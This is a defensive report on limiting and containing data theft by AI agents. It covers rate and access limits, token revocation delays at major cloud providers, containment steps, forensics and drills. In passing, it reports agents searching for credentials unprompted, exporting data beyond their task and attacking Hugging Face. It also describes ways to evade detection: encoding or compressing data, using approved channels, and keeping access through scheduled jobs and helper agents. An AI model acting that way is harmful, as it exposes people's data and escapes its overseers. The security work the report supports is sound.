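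Canaries that trigger on a read produce more false alarms. A nightly backup reads every row, including the fictitious customers, so the company has to exempt it, and a thief who takes over the backup account won't trigger the canary either. An honest employee's agent may also set one off, since GitGuardian's agent sometimes searched for credentials unprompted. Such an alarm shows that the agent looked for secrets, but not that anyone intended to steal them.

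### Data on its way out

Outgoing traffic is the last place to detect a theft, and some of the data has usually gone by then. If an alarm takes five seconds to react to an upload of 100 MB a second, 500,000 rows, or 5% of the table, have already left. If an agent first collects the files into an archive, the defender has an extra signal to detect before the data leaves.

Monitoring software can check the volume, destination and content of traffic. Volume is a good way to detect a 10 GB copy but a poor way to detect a summary. The email in Ben Naim's example has fewer than 12 bytes for each of the 2,400 customers, which is too little for full records but enough for a short name or a contract value. Ben Naim points out that such a message is well below the size that normally triggers data-loss prevention software.

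The destination may not reveal the theft either, since agents often send data through services the company has approved, such as its own email system. In DTEX's archive test, the files went to Anthropic, an expected destination at a company that has approved Claude. The connection to an AI provider is encrypted, so a network monitor can detect a permitted connection but can't read what it carries. Li and colleagues note that sensitive data can travel inside ordinary prompts. Software on the employee's computer can record more, and DTEX treats the agent's messages to Anthropic as strong evidence because they describe almost word for word what the agent is trying to do.

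Content inspection looks for recognisable patterns, such as 16 digits that form a valid card number. An agent can defeat it by rewriting records as prose or encoding them. A person could do the same by hand, but only for a few records at a time. On the model route, rewriting adds little to the time the model already spends reading. On the direct route, one extra command can compress and encrypt the whole table before the upload, so the inspection software can detect only a large file it cannot open.

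## How do rate limits and access limits reduce the loss?

Limits reduce the loss before any alarm is raised and don't depend on recognising a thief. A rate limit caps how many requests, rows or bytes one identity may take in a given time, which lowers r in the model of data loss. An access limit lowers D, the amount of data within reach. In the running example, a cap of 333 rows a minute would stretch the theft of the whole table from 100 seconds to about three weeks. If the account manager's login could open only her own 400 customers, she could take at most 400 rows, however fast her agent copied them.

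### From tolerable loss to a speed limit

A company can work backwards from the loss it could tolerate. Since the loss grows as r × T, a company that wants to lose at most L rows has to keep the rate at or below this value:

r = L / T

Suppose the company could tolerate losing 10,000 of its 10 million customer records.

| Response time T | Highest rate that keeps the loss to 10,000 rows | Time to copy the whole table at that rate |
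|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10,000 rows a minute | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2,000 rows a minute | About 3.5 days |
| 30 minutes | 333 rows a minute | About 21 days |
| 160 minutes | 62.5 rows a minute | About 111 days |

A faster response therefore benefits honest users too. A company that cuts its response time from 30 minutes to one minute can let everyone read data 30 times as fast without increasing the risk.

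T has to be counted from the first unauthorised read. In the account manager's case, the alert came an hour after that. A company that counted only the 30 minutes its analysts needed after the alert would set the cap at 333 rows a minute and lose 30,000 rows instead of the 10,000 it had planned for.

The rule also assumes that somebody responds. A thief who never triggers an alarm could take about 480,000 rows a day at 333 a minute. Adding a daily cap would reduce that loss. The account manager normally opens a few dozen records a day, so a cap of 1,000 would rarely interfere with her work, and a thief using her account would need ten days to take 10,000. The system can enforce the per-minute and daily caps together.

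### Bursts and extra accounts

People and agents work in bursts, so a strict cap of 333 rows a minute would block a salesperson who opens a list of 500 customers and then reads nothing for an hour. The usual solution is a token bucket. Its tokens are called permits here to avoid confusion with model tokens and access tokens. Each account has a store of up to b permits, and reading a row uses one. The system adds r permits a minute until the store is full. When the store is empty, the system refuses or delays further reads.

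In the worst case, a thief starts with a full store and spends all b permits at once. During the response time, at most r × T new permits arrive, so:

loss ≤ b + rT

With a burst allowance b of 4,000 rows and a 30-minute response, the company would have to lower the rate limit r to 200 rows a minute to keep the loss to 10,000 rows. An agent copying 100 MB a second would take the first 4,000 rows in 0.04 seconds. No response is fast enough to save those rows, so b should be no larger than the number of rows the company would accept losing without warning.

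A thief who controls n identities, each with its own store, can take n times as much:

loss ≤ n(b + rT)

If each identity is limited to 10,000 rows, an employee with her own account and nine agents could take 100,000. Separate identities make an agent's activity easier to detect, but they also multiply the total a person can take unless all of that person's identities share a single allowance, as an organisation's agents share its Anthropic usage limits. The number of identities also needs a limit, because some agents can create others to do part of their work. ASD and its partners advise against letting agents delegate work without approval unless the delegation expires at a set time and the system records who granted it.

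Many limits count requests instead of rows. If one request can return at most k rows, the bound becomes k(b + rT), with b and r counted in requests. At 60 requests a minute and 1,000 rows a request, a thief could take 1.8 million rows in half an hour. If nothing limits the rows per request, a single export command can copy the table while staying far below the request limit.

### The virus throttle

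Engineers slowed software down to gain time long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s, computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) began to spread faster than people could respond. In January 2003, one infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes.

Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), noted that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. His "virus throttle" therefore limited only the rate of connections to new machines. Twycross and Williamson, in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* (2003), built a working version that stopped a real worm, Nimda-D, in under a second. The throttle was designed to stop worms from spreading to other machines, not to prevent the initial infection. Because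 an insider already has access, this makes it a closer model for insider incidents than most defences of its time.

The same idea could apply to customer records. The account manager rereads the records of the same 400 customers every week, so the database could count only records she hasn't opened recently toward a cap. An export of other people's customers would reach the cap almost at once, while her ordinary work would stay under it.

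But this evidence comes from worms, and some of it does not apply to data theft. A worm has to reach many machines to do its damage, whereas a thief may want only a few records. Williamson reported that a similar throttle for email slowed viruses without affecting normal traffic, but normal email looks very different from a virus sending messages to one new address after another. A legitimate export of 50,000 customer records, however, looks much like a theft of those records. An employee who steals the records of customers she already serves would also never reach a cap on access to customers she hasn't dealt with before.

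### Where should the limit sit?

A company can set a limit at the database, the API, an agent gateway (a server that passes agents' tool calls on to other systems) or the network's connection to the internet, and it can count something different at each.

| Place | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Rows read from the live table by each database account | Which person or agent is behind a shared account, and reads from backups and other copies |
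| API | Requests by each access token, and rows if the company sets it up to count them | Direct connections to the database |
| Agent gateway | Each agent's tool calls, and the task they belong to | Employees' own exports, agents that don't use the gateway, and data that a shell command moves directly |
| Network exit | Bytes sent to each destination | The number of rows in an encrypted or compressed file, and anything copied to a USB drive |

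The database is the best place for a cap on rows, because every read of the live table passes through it, whether the read comes from a person, a script or an agent. The main weakness of a cap there is the shared account. If the sales application signs in to the database with one account for all 300 salespeople, the database cannot tell which of them is reading, and a cap low enough to stop a thief would stop the whole department. The application then has to pass each user's identity to the database or enforce the cap itself.

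An agent gateway, by contrast, can detect that a request for 2,400 customer rows came from an agent whose task was to answer one support ticket. But an employee who runs an agent on her own computer may bypass the gateway, and on the direct route it may handle only the short command that starts the copy.

A cap on all traffic leaving the network is too blunt to be the main limit. To hold a thief to 10,000 rows of 1 kB in 30 minutes, the cap would have to be about 44 kilobits a second, which is slower than a late-1990s telephone modem and too slow for any office to work. If the thief compressed the data to a fifth of its size, even that cap would let 50,000 rows through. A cap makes more sense for traffic to destinations the company doesn't know, with a list of approved destinations for ordinary business.

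Whoever administers a limit can usually lift it. A database administrator planning a theft could raise her own limit first, so someone else needs to approve changes to the limits.

### What do existing quotas protect?

Most cloud services already have rate limits, but often use them to share out capacity. Anthropic's standard limits for its current mid-priced models, for instance, would let an agent read between 240,000 and 1.2 million of the example's customer rows during a 30-minute incident response, depending on the tier. That is 24 to 120 times the tolerable loss. The limits are the same for a customer list and a public web page, and customers can move to a higher tier.

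Salesforce's request limit did not prevent the theft from Cloudflare in August 2025 either. The attacker had checked the limit three days before the bulk export, so they could have planned the export around it.

Official advice makes the same division. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) recommends rate limits on queries to AI models, but lists them under "unbounded consumption", next to limits on computing resources. It puts its advice on restricting access to sensitive data under a separate heading, "excessive agency".

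A quota meant to manage capacity can still reduce a loss, as Anthropic's limits do on the model route. But a provider's default isn't based on how much data a company can tolerate losing or how quickly it can respond, so a company that wants to protect its data has to use those two factors to set its own cap.

### Reaching less data

Access limits follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires. In *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (Aryan, 2026), Microsoft vice-president Mike Yeh says this should be the default for agents. ISACA's sponsored post describes how OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, extends the principle to "least agency". This restricts what an agent can do, how often it can act and where it may run, so it limits both access and speed.

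The simplest access limit is a permission tied to the task. Restricting the account manager to her own 400 customers would shrink D by 99.996%. An agent could copy those 400 rows in a few milliseconds, but it could take no more than that even if nobody noticed for a month. ASD and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

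Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. ASD and its partners recommend using credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Expiry alone does little against a fast copy. If an access token is valid for an hour, an agent copying 100 MB a second could copy the table 36 times before the token expires. With a cap of 333 rows a minute as well, the agent could copy about 20,000 rows in that hour, or about 1,700 if the token lasted five minutes. Short expiry protects best against a thief who has stolen a token and cannot renew it, because an employee who is still signed in can get another.

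Masking hides part of a record. A support agent may need a customer's name and the last four digits of a card number, but not the full number or the contract's value. A thief who copies masked records gets less from each row. The database or the API has to apply the mask, because a mask applied only on the screen leaves the full values available to anyone who can send a query.

An agent often needs only totals, not individual records. For a report on sales by region, the database can return a dozen totals instead of 10 million records. But totals can reveal individual records. A thief can ask for the combined contract value of 50 customers, then of the same group without one of them, and subtract to get that customer's value. An agent can repeat this thousands of times, which would be tedious for a person. Requiring each total to cover a minimum number of customers makes this harder but doesn't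 prevent it, since both groups in this example are large, while a cap on queries slows it down.

Lists of approved destinations restrict where data can go. They would stop the account manager's upload to her personal cloud storage, but not a theft through an approved service such as email.

The last measure is a second approval for bulk exports. If an export of more than 1,000 rows needed approval, the 90 minutes the analyst and her colleagues spent deciding would pass before the first row left, so an agent's speed would make no difference. The system would have to add up each account's exports over the day, or a thief could avoid approval by exporting 999 rows at a time.

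ASD and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, including sending data out of the network. They say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. For insider incidents, the approver also has to be someone other than the person directing the agent, because a dishonest employee would approve her own agent's request.

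### Refusing a request where the data resides

Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, an opinion article from November 2026, argues that the system holding the data should refuse unauthorised requests before anyone has identified a threat. In its invented example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise one customer's engineering drawings. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, which it is allowed to do, and then requests a single drawing that belongs to another customer. The volume of activity doesn't reveal the problem, but a file service that enforces the limits of the vendor's assignment can refuse the request, whether the cause is a mistake, a stolen password or an AI agent. If those limits exist only in a contract or in the agent's instructions, the security team may learn of the breach after the drawing has left the system.

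Official guidance supports much of this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand), recommends that a central policy service check an agent's identity and permissions at every request. One of its scenarios shows why a single check at start-up is not enough. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. Because the agent keeps relying on old permissions, the attacker gains access to functions that should have needed a fresh check each time.

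A central service can decide whether to allow a request, but the database must query that service and enforce its decision. If only the agent gateway queries the service, an employee with a direct connection to the database bypasses the check.

The guidance also advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of the customer table. The guidance recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity, but gives no figures.

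In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out by themselves. The September changes to its information security manual, the *ISM* (2026), recommend that systems account for context and risk before granting access. They also recommend that only administrators be able to approve outside applications' connections through OAuth, the standard that lets a user give another application access to her data without sharing her password. Organisations should review these connections at least every six months and remove unused applications and excessive permissions.

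This advice would stop an employee from connecting a personal AI agent to her work account without approval. It would have helped less in the Salesloft Drift thefts, where companies had deliberately connected the chatbot, unless a review had found that the chatbot could read more than it needed.

In the United States, NIST has asked how to control agents' access but has not yet settled on answers. The February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues proposes a project to test existing standards on agents inside organisations, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. One candidate is Next Generation Access Control, which can change permissions automatically when an event occurs and could, for example, withdraw an agent's access to a customer's record when the support ticket closes. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing for *Advancing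 Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### The cost to legitimate work

A cap strict enough to contain a thief can also stop the company's own work. The table shows how long three ordinary jobs would take under the caps set for response times of 30 minutes and one minute.

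| Job | Rows | At 333 rows a minute | At 10,000 rows a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales report | 50,000 | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| Mailing to a group of customers | 200,000 | 10 hours | 20 minutes |
| Nightly backup | 10 million | 21 days | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Even if the company responded to every theft within a minute, the rate limit would still be too low for the backup to finish overnight. Jobs like this need an exemption, which makes the exempt account the most useful one to steal. The company can reduce this risk by allowing the backup account to run only one query, at one time of night, and to send the result only to the company's own storage. A thief who took over the account could then start a backup but not send it elsewhere. The backup is another copy of the table, so it needs its own access limits.

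For irregular jobs such as the mailing, a manager can approve a temporary increase in the limit for a named purpose. If managers received too many requests, they would soon approve them without proper checks. Limits that interfere with daily work may also encourage people to keep private copies of the data, which the database's cap doesn't cover.

Eurasia Review suggests a test for companies that buy automated services. The company sets up harmless test records, some of them outside the supplier's assignment. It then checks the service's own logs to see whether the authorised work finishes without unnecessary delay and whether the service refuses every other request before it discloses anything. The same test would work for an employee's agent. Before it chooses a cap, a company needs to know both how much the limit delays authorised work and how well it protects data, and the test measures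 both.

### When a few records are the whole loss

The rule r = L / T is useful only when the company can tolerate losing some records. For a master password, the terms of a secret merger or the name of an informant, L is zero, and so is the highest safe rate. At 333 records a minute, a thief could take 100 passwords and keys, the number in the Qubole case, in about 18 seconds.

In such cases, protection has to come from access limits. Few accounts should be able to open the record, and each reading can require a second person's approval. If the record is an encryption key, software can sometimes send data to a protected service that encrypts or decrypts it, so the key never leaves the service. These limits don't slow ordinary work much, because people rarely need to read such records.

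Valuable records that an employee uses every day are harder to protect. The account manager needs the contract terms of her 30 best customers to do her job, so no access limit can withhold them from her. At 333 rows a minute, her agent could read all 30 in less than six seconds.

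## How quickly can an agent's access be cut off, and what must follow?

An administrator can pause an AI agent's process in under a second, but disabling the account it uses can leave the agent able to read and copy data for up to 90 more minutes. This delay is the last part of the response time. Once the access has ended, the organisation still has to find out what the agent read and tell the people affected.

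### Six ways to stop an agent

Suppose the account manager runs an agent on her office computer. It exports customer records from the sales system and uploads them to her personal storage. The security team could stop it in six ways. In the table, the times for Microsoft Entra, AWS and Google come from the providers or from outside tests. The other times are rough estimates.

| Method | What it stops | What survives | Time to take effect |
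|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the process | The agent's next step on that computer | Exports already running on another system, helper agents elsewhere, every credential | Under a second |
| End the session | Requests through that sign-in | Other sessions, and access tokens already issued | Seconds, but up to an hour for some applications connected to AWS |
| Revoke access tokens | Requests to services that check for revocation | Tokens for other services, and passwords or secrets that can obtain new tokens | Entra: often 10 seconds to 5 minutes, sometimes up to 15 |
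| Disable the identity | New sign-ins and new access tokens | Tokens already issued, and any other identity the agent can use | Entra: up to 90 minutes at services that do not check for revocation |
| Rotate secrets (replace them and cancel the old ones) | New sign-ins with the old secret | Tokens obtained with it, and any keys or accounts the agent created | About 4 seconds for an AWS key, up to 23 minutes for a Google API key |
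| Block outgoing traffic | Uploads through the company's network | Reads inside the network, copies to a USB drive, agents on outside servers | Seconds |

Pausing an agent's process preserves its memory, which may hold prompts and credentials that investigators need. Ending the process destroys that evidence. Neither action stops work the agent has already handed to another system. If the agent has requested a bulk export, the sales system keeps preparing the file, and anyone with a valid access token can download it.

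Blocking outgoing traffic protects data that the agent has collected but not yet sent, even if a separate program does the upload.

### Why does a disabled account still work?

An application that signs in through Entra usually receives an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Entra signs the access token, which contains the holder's permissions and an expiry time. The service that stores the data checks the signature and expiry time without contacting Entra, so an unexpired token still passes these checks after an administrator disables the account.

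*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), published on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW, explains that disabling an account and revoking its sessions normally cancels only the refresh tokens, so an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes. In earlier tests, Fabian Bader found that one Microsoft service sometimes rejected such tokens sooner.

Microsoft tried issuing tokens with shorter lives, but this made applications less reliable without removing the risk, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. Entra now notifies a service of events such as an account being disabled, its password changing or its refresh tokens being revoked. The service then rejects the account's access tokens before they expire. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes.

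ERNW measured the delay by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams, which hold files and chats, mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked access. Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach most Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so it presents the results only as indications.

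Rules that limit requests to certain network addresses took effect immediately in every test. Under such a rule, the service can reject a token used from any other address. This protects well against a thief who has taken a token to another computer, but it would not stop the account manager's agent, which sends its requests from her desk.

Most services lack this form of revocation. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found signs of support in only 33. Azure Key Vault and Azure Storage, which hold the passwords and files that thieves took in several of the recorded cases, showed none. The application also has to ask for a revocable token, and some of Microsoft's own applications often don't.

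Revocable tokens can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft relies on events, not expiry, to end access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If nobody notices the theft, no event revokes the token, and it works for a whole day. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services. A company can bring it back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

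Microsoft's scheme has two limits that matter particularly for insiders. It does not support guest accounts, which contractors often have, and removing someone from a group may take up to a day to have any effect. A manager who removes the account manager from the "sales" group could therefore wrongly assume that she has lost her access. Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions when a change has to apply at once.

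Agents with their own machine identities are covered even less. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the scheme applies to them only on requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, the machine accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages. Where it does apply, an administrator can mark an application's identity as compromised and Entra will revoke its access, as Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes. Changing the application's secret is not enough, because tokens it has already obtained still work, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose tokens within minutes* (2026).

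### Changes that take time to spread

In AWS, by contrast, people and programs take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for it. According to AWS, these last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. AWS cannot recall the credentials, but its *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks their permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore cut off access by denying the credentials all permissions.

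The denial still has to reach every server that enforces it. Each of AWS's many data centres may use a stored copy of the old permissions until that copy times out, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*. AWS notes that the administrator's screen shows the new rule immediately, while the systems that grant access lag behind. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* allows a few minutes for the change to take effect. Agavriloae, in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, measured a delay of about four seconds. He advises denying access at the level of the whole organisation first, because an account with wide powers might otherwise undo its own denial.

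AWS also has a button that revokes all of a role's current sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it cuts off everyone who assumed the role before the click or in roughly the next 30 seconds, to allow time for the change to spread through AWS's systems. If 20 people and six agents share the role, all of them lose access, and some may lose unsaved work. Anyone who assumes the role a minute later is unaffected, so a thief who can still sign in can regain access.

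Disabling the person's account first can also fail. AWS warns that a user with an open session on its sign-in portal can keep taking on new roles after an administrator disables her account. Its procedure is to deny her access across the organisation, then remove her assigned permissions, and only then disable her account. AWS adds that some connected applications may stay open for up to an hour after the portal session expires.

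How long a deleted Google credential keeps working depends on its type. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports tests by Aikido Security in which service account keys worked for about five seconds after deletion, a newer type of key for about a minute, and ordinary API keys for up to 23 minutes. The owner cannot see whether a deleted key still works or make it fail sooner, according to CyberInsider's *Google won’t fix API key staying active for 23 mins after deletion*. Google told the researchers that the delay is a known property of its system, not a vulnerability.

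The next table applies some of these delays to the example's 10 million customer records. It assumes that somebody orders the cut-off the moment the copying starts.

| Delay before the cut-off works | Rows lost at the 333-a-minute cap | Rows lost on the model route (40,000 a minute) | Rows lost at 100 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (AWS key) | 22 | 2,700 | 400,000 |
| 40 seconds (SharePoint, slower end) | 220 | 27,000 | 4 million |
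| 5 minutes (Exchange, slower end) | 1,700 | 200,000 | All |
| 23 minutes (Google API key, slowest) | 7,700 | 920,000 | All |
| 90 minutes (Entra token that nobody can revoke) | 30,000 | 3.6 million | All |

These delays depend on the provider, so they are the same for an employee as for an intruder. Without a rate limit, only the quickest methods protect much of the table from a fast agent. With a rate limit, a delay of several minutes is tolerable, but an access token that still works 90 minutes after the account is disabled lets the agent take 30,000 rows, three times the 10,000 the company was prepared to lose.

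### A containment order for the example

In the original example, the account manager exported another 10,000 records between the decision to cut her off at 16:30 and the end of her session at 16:40. Suppose her agent is exporting at the same 1,000 records a minute, and the security team has already prepared its commands. The times below are assumptions.

| Time | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16:30:00 | Cut her computer off from every network connection except the security team's own | Stops exports and uploads by the agent and by any program it has started there |
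| 16:30:20 | In the sales system, cancel her open exports, end her sessions and deny her account and the agent's identity | Stops copies of the agent on other machines |
| 16:31 | Revoke the tokens of both identities and disable them | Prevents new sign-ins |
| 16:33 | Pause the agent's process and copy its memory | Preserves prompts and credentials |
| 16:40 | Look for scheduled jobs, helper agents, new keys and connected applications | Finds other ways back in |
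| 17:00 | Rotate every secret the agent could read | Makes copied credentials useless |
| 18:01 | Try the old access tokens at each service | The last ordinary token should have expired 90 minutes after 16:31 |

If each of the first two actions takes 20 seconds, the export ends by 16:30:40, after fewer than 700 further records instead of 10,000. Disabling the account comes third because it is the slowest to affect an agent that is already signed in.

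If the agent runs on an outside provider's servers, isolating her computer won't stop it, so responders have to cut off access to the sales system first. Two people, or one script, could take both steps at once. AWS's *Revoke user access* recommends automating its steps, and its procedure assumes that the organisation-wide denial rule exists before the incident.

### Jobs, helpers and copies

A scheduled job can restart the theft after the team cuts off the agent's access. If the agent has scheduled an export for two in the morning under a service account, disabling the account manager's own account leaves that job in place. The team has to search for jobs by who created them as well as by the account they run under.

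Helper agents are easier to stop if the company has arranged for their sessions to be labelled. In AWS, an administrator can require each session to carry a source identity, a label that names the person or agent that started it. According to AWS, nobody can change the label afterwards, and it stays attached when one role is used to take on another. A single rule blocking sessions with the account manager's label would then stop her main agent and every helper that inherited the label, while colleagues using the same roles could keep working. A helper that signs in with a separate password does not inherit the label, so the rule would not stop it.

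The company must replace any copied credentials. Before replacing one, it has to know which programs depend on it, or it may cause an outage. Afterwards it should check what the identity created while the credential was exposed, as GitGuardian advises in Help Net Security. New keys, accounts and permissions are the usual ways to keep access, and they still work after the old credential is replaced.

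Some copied credentials belong to another organisation, which has to revoke them itself. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating its own agents' actions. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

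### Stopping an honest agent halfway

Containment can damage data when the alarm is false. Suppose an agent is merging duplicate customer accounts. It copies the orders from one account to the other, then deletes the first account. If the security team stops it between these steps, the orders exist in both accounts, and an agent that restarts the merge may create a third copy.

A database can prevent this by treating both steps as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction normally covers one database, while an agent may also have sent an email or ordered a refund. Companies can reduce the damage by having the agent record each completed step and by numbering each operation so that the receiving system ignores repeats.

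Data theft requires reading and sending, so the team can often block both and let a write in progress finish. Letting it finish would be a mistake if the team suspects destruction. Storm-3168 tried to delete a storage account every four seconds, so a 30-second delay would have allowed seven more attempts.

Restoring access also takes time, so an employee whose account is disabled by mistake could be locked out of email for longer than a real thief would have kept access to it. According to Microsoft, if an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

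### Response inside the agent's own loop

Researchers have also tried making the agent contain its own incidents. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for incidents after each of an agent's actions. A developer writes each rule in three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a plain-English description of what counts as an incident, and instructions for fixing it. In one example, running Python code triggers a check for whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If one is, the instructions are to delete the copy and look for others.

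When the agent uses the named tool, AIR has it examine its surroundings and decide whether the check applies. If it does, the agent carries out the instructions and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans before any tool runs.

AIR was tested with GPT-5 on 1,210 risky tasks. Most involved writing and running code, and others involved household chores in a simulated home or work in a web browser. The agents refused or failed many of the tasks but caused 757 incidents, and AIR detected 729 of them. The success rates for detection, for repair where repair was possible, and for preventing a repeat were all above 90%.

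For data theft, the individual categories are more informative than the average. The agent copied sensitive files in 14 tasks, and AIR detected and removed every copy. The agent also posted sensitive files online in 25 tasks. AIR detected all 25, but the researchers did not score repair because nobody can undo publication. The same was true when the agent only read sensitive files.

Average times, in seconds, were as follows.

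| Type of agent | Deciding that an incident had occurred | Containment and recovery | Writing a rule against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated home | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Xiao and colleagues warn that these times are not directly comparable with figures for whole breaches, which often span days or months. AIR's times cover single steps within the agent's loop, starting when a rule is triggered. In the running example, timing would start only after the tool call had finished, so an agent that copied the whole table with one 100-second command would have all 10 million rows before the check began. If the export tool returned at most 10,000 rows per call, AIR might stop the agent after the first batch.

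When the agent had to work out its own repair without written instructions, the success rate in the browser fell from 98% to 77%, and the response took a third longer. The new rules also prevented repeat incidents. In a series of 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks. The checks lengthened safe tasks by 40% or more. AIR relies on the agent's own judgement, so it is better suited to an agent that makes mistakes than to one that an outsider has hijacked. A dishonest employee could also run an agent without AIR.

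### What did the agent read?

After containment, investigators need to establish which rows the agent could reach, which it read and which left the company. Logs often record the query but not the rows it returned. If the log shows that the agent requested all customers in one region at 14:05, investigators can run the same query on a backup from that time, since the live table may have changed. If they know only that 160 MB left the sales system and that each row takes up 1 kB, they can estimate that about 160,000 rows were taken. If the data was compressed, the true number would be higher.

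A company that finds no evidence of data theft needs to word that finding carefully. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs under review does not prove that nothing left. A company that has not turned on logging of file reads could truthfully report that it found no bulk extraction in its logs, whether or not data was taken.

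Investigators should also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls with their results, standing instructions and model version. Some of this may disappear quickly, because agents often run in temporary environments and an AI provider may delete conversations after a set time. Containment can also make the record less clear. According to Hackread, after a Google API key is deleted, one of Google's traffic graphs groups all further attempts to use it under "UNKNOWN", so investigators should note the key's identity and activity before deletion.

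If the employee and the agent share an account, the prompts help to show which of them was responsible. If the account manager asked for every customer's contract value, she committed the theft. If she asked for help with Monday's meeting and the agent exported the table, the agent exceeded its task. If the instruction came from a document the agent had opened, an outsider may have hijacked the agent.

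The company usually has to notify people before it has finished investigating. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16, 2026, three days after the intruder's last recorded action. It said the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still assessing whether the intruder had also reached customers' or partners' data. A fuller report followed on July 27. Dubach considers the first notice appropriately cautious. In the running example, the company could tell its customers at once that an employee had exported records without permission, and later tell each of the 160,000 which details she took.

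### Using agents to read the logs

An agent can produce more evidence in a weekend than people can read in a week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, but the saving is an estimate because it did not time a human team on the same log.

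Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the commercial models were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company again.

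*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the later technical report, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Investigators recovered them from an outside code-running service that the intruding agents had used, then matched them with Hugging Face's logs. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the encrypted commands. Matching two independent records is a useful check because a language model summarising thousands of events can miss or misread one.

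A true insider's log would probably cause fewer refusals. The account manager's agent used ordinary export commands, which look nothing like an attack. But the log might contain customers' personal data, so sending it to an outside provider could itself be a disclosure. In both cases, the company needs to choose and approve a model before the incident.

### Drills with a stopwatch

SANS, which trains security staff and sells courses on these skills, lists nine questions based on a July 2026 intrusion that matches Hugging Face's. Each is meant to have a concrete answer, and several can be answered by timing the work. SANS asks how long it would take to rotate every credential, human and non-human, and when the company last did so in practice. It also asks how long the team would need to establish what a randomly chosen service account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach, and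 how long to produce one reliable timeline from a weekend's evidence. Another question is whether the team could switch to another model without a new purchase if an AI provider refused to process that evidence.

A revocation drill can copy ERNW's method. The company creates a test account and has a harmless agent read one fictitious record every second from each important service. Someone then orders the agent contained, and the team records when the last read succeeds at each service. The longest delay between the order and a last successful read is the time to plan for. The test agent should also have a scheduled job, a helper and a second copy of its access token, because a drill with a single process would miss access that continues after that process stops.

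When a company rotates a secret, it needs to measure how long it takes for every program to work with the new secret and for the old one to fail everywhere. Testers should keep trying the old secret from several regions, since Aikido found large regional differences at Google. They should also count the programs that break. Collab365 Spaces suggests starting with an application that is not in live use and practising its recovery as well as its shutdown.

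An evidence drill can use the same test agent. The agent's operators know exactly which records it read, so they can check the investigators' list against the true one. If the investigators miss a tenth of the records in a drill, they will probably miss some in a real incident too.

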